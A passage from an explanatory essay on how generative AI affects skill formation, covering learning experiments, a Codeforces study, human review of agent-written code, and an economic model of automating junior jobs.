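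AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied with AI did better on a later test taken without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such experiments, puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the others. A smaller gain remained a week later. The students who benefited had mostly asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

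These experiments suggest that the effect depends on whether people use AI to do the task or to understand it. But people in each experiment chose how to use it, so a trial that randomly assigned some people to receive only explanations and others only finished answers would be better evidence.

Longer-term evidence comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Users with more of these signs generally improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one major contest, more signs of AI use went with better results when AI was forbidden. The likely explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing.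 The study can't prove this, because it didn't control who used AI. But it suggests that employers should test applicants without AI, since two programmers who produce the same work with AI may differ greatly in what they could correct without it.

### Who reviews the code that agents write

When AI agents write most of a company's code, its engineers spend more time reviewing code than writing it. The current reviewers mostly learned to recognize bad code by writing it and finding out why it failed. If new engineers leave both the writing and the fixing to agents, they may become reviewers without the skill the job requires. They would then catch few mistakes from the start, and the company might not notice while its older reviewers were still there.

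This matters most for the agents' less obvious mistakes, such as a bug that occasionally loses a customer's record in a program that otherwise runs normally. Unlike a crash, it may go unnoticed unless the reviewer can find the error in the code. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the engineers with AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors in code.

An obvious reply is that agents can check code too. A second agent can read every line, write tests and run them, and it doesn't get bored. A company could reasonably prefer a good automated checker to a large group of mediocre human ones. If the agent finds more errors than a human reviewer would, the loss of human debugging skill matters less, much as few people now need to do long division.

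People would still have to find the errors the checker misses, which may be the hardest ones. Suppose one agent makes 100 errors and a second agent catches 90. A person who could find half of the original 100 may find fewer than half of the remaining ten, since those are more likely to be subtle or to come from a misunderstanding both agents share. The company would then need fewer but more skilled reviewers.

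People would also have to decide what the program should do. Michigan's fraud software followed its rules correctly, so a checking agent that compared the code with the rules would have approved it. Someone needed to recognize that a missed deadline was not evidence of fraud. This takes knowledge of the program's subject and users more than of programming, so a company might do better to keep an experienced benefits examiner than another engineer.

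Finally, someone has to know whether the checker works. A company can plant errors in the code and count how many the checker finds, but the person who designs the errors has to know which ones would matter. A company without such a person could ask another AI system to design the errors, but it would then have to trust that system.

People may also be able to learn to review code without spending years writing it. If engineers learn from running into errors, a company could give trainees faulty programs to fix, with an AI tutor that explains but doesn't give the answer. Shen and Tamkin's results are compatible with this idea, but their study didn't test it. Such training would take time that junior engineers used to spend producing work the company could sell.

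### A model of automating junior jobs

If AI can do the work of junior staff, companies may hire fewer juniors or pay them less, and so have fewer experienced people later. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model the economic effects in *Immiserizing Automation* and find that automating junior jobs can reduce total output in the long run if it saves only a little money. By contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies", which also save little, raise productivity slightly.

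In the model, people work for two periods. They can take an ordinary job that pays the same in both, or enter a skilled career in which they must be juniors before they can be seniors. A skilled firm's output is *S*^*α* × (*J* + *k*)^(1 − *α*), where *S* is the work of seniors, *J* is the work of juniors and *k* is junior work done by machines, which can't replace seniors. The exponent *α* is more than a half, so experience is valuable.

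When a machine becomes slightly cheaper than a junior, junior pay falls to match the machine's cost. Senior pay rises because seniors are more productive when junior work is cheap. If the saving is very small, the senior's gain almost exactly equals the junior's loss, so total career pay stays about the same. But more of it comes later, which makes the career less attractive because people value early income more.

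To see why output then falls, suppose that money received in the first period would earn 50% interest by the second, so that 150 later is worth only 100 now.

| Choice | Pay in first period | Pay in second period | Total pay | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 100 | 100 | 200 | 166.7 |
| Skilled career before automation | 70 | 145 | 215 | 166.7 |
| Skilled career after automation | 67 | 148 | 215 | 165.7 |

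This worker is indifferent between the two choices before automation but prefers the ordinary job afterwards. In the model, workers' pay equals what they add to output, so the economy loses 15 over her career when she switches. If the machine saves almost nothing, its direct benefit is too small to make up for the output lost when workers leave. If it saves a lot, senior pay rises by much more than junior pay falls, and output grows.

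Workers who are already senior when the machines arrive gain, because they get the higher senior pay without having accepted the lower junior pay. Later generations in the skilled career are worse off. Output rises at first, while the experienced workers trained earlier are still working, and falls only when they retire.

Asriyan and colleagues nevertheless prove that this outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A policy that prevented the decline, such as a tax on machines that replace juniors, would make today's seniors worse off. This is a narrow sense of efficiency, and they accept that a government might still want to act for reasons of fairness. Their result also assumes that workers can borrow freely and that markets work perfectly. They cite other models in which automation reduces training inefficiently because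 firms and workers can't make contracts that reflect the full value of learning.

Asriyan and colleagues' evidence is about robots in the United States rather than AI. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces aged more, and the pay gap between younger and older workers grew. These findings fit the model, but they don't show that robots made the country poorer. Asriyan and colleagues estimate that, with realistic cost savings, robots raised total output, though workers leaving the labor force almost canceled the growth in measured GDP.

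The model's prediction reverses if machines replace seniors instead. Pay then shifts toward the start of a career, more people enter the profession, and output rises even when the savings are small. The model's forecast for programming is unclear, because agents that write simple code do a junior's work, but agents that review code do part of a senior's. In the model, everyone who works as a junior also becomes a competent senior. If juniors actually learn as little as the engineers who had AI write all their code, a company could run short of capable reviewers even if it hires as many juniors as before.
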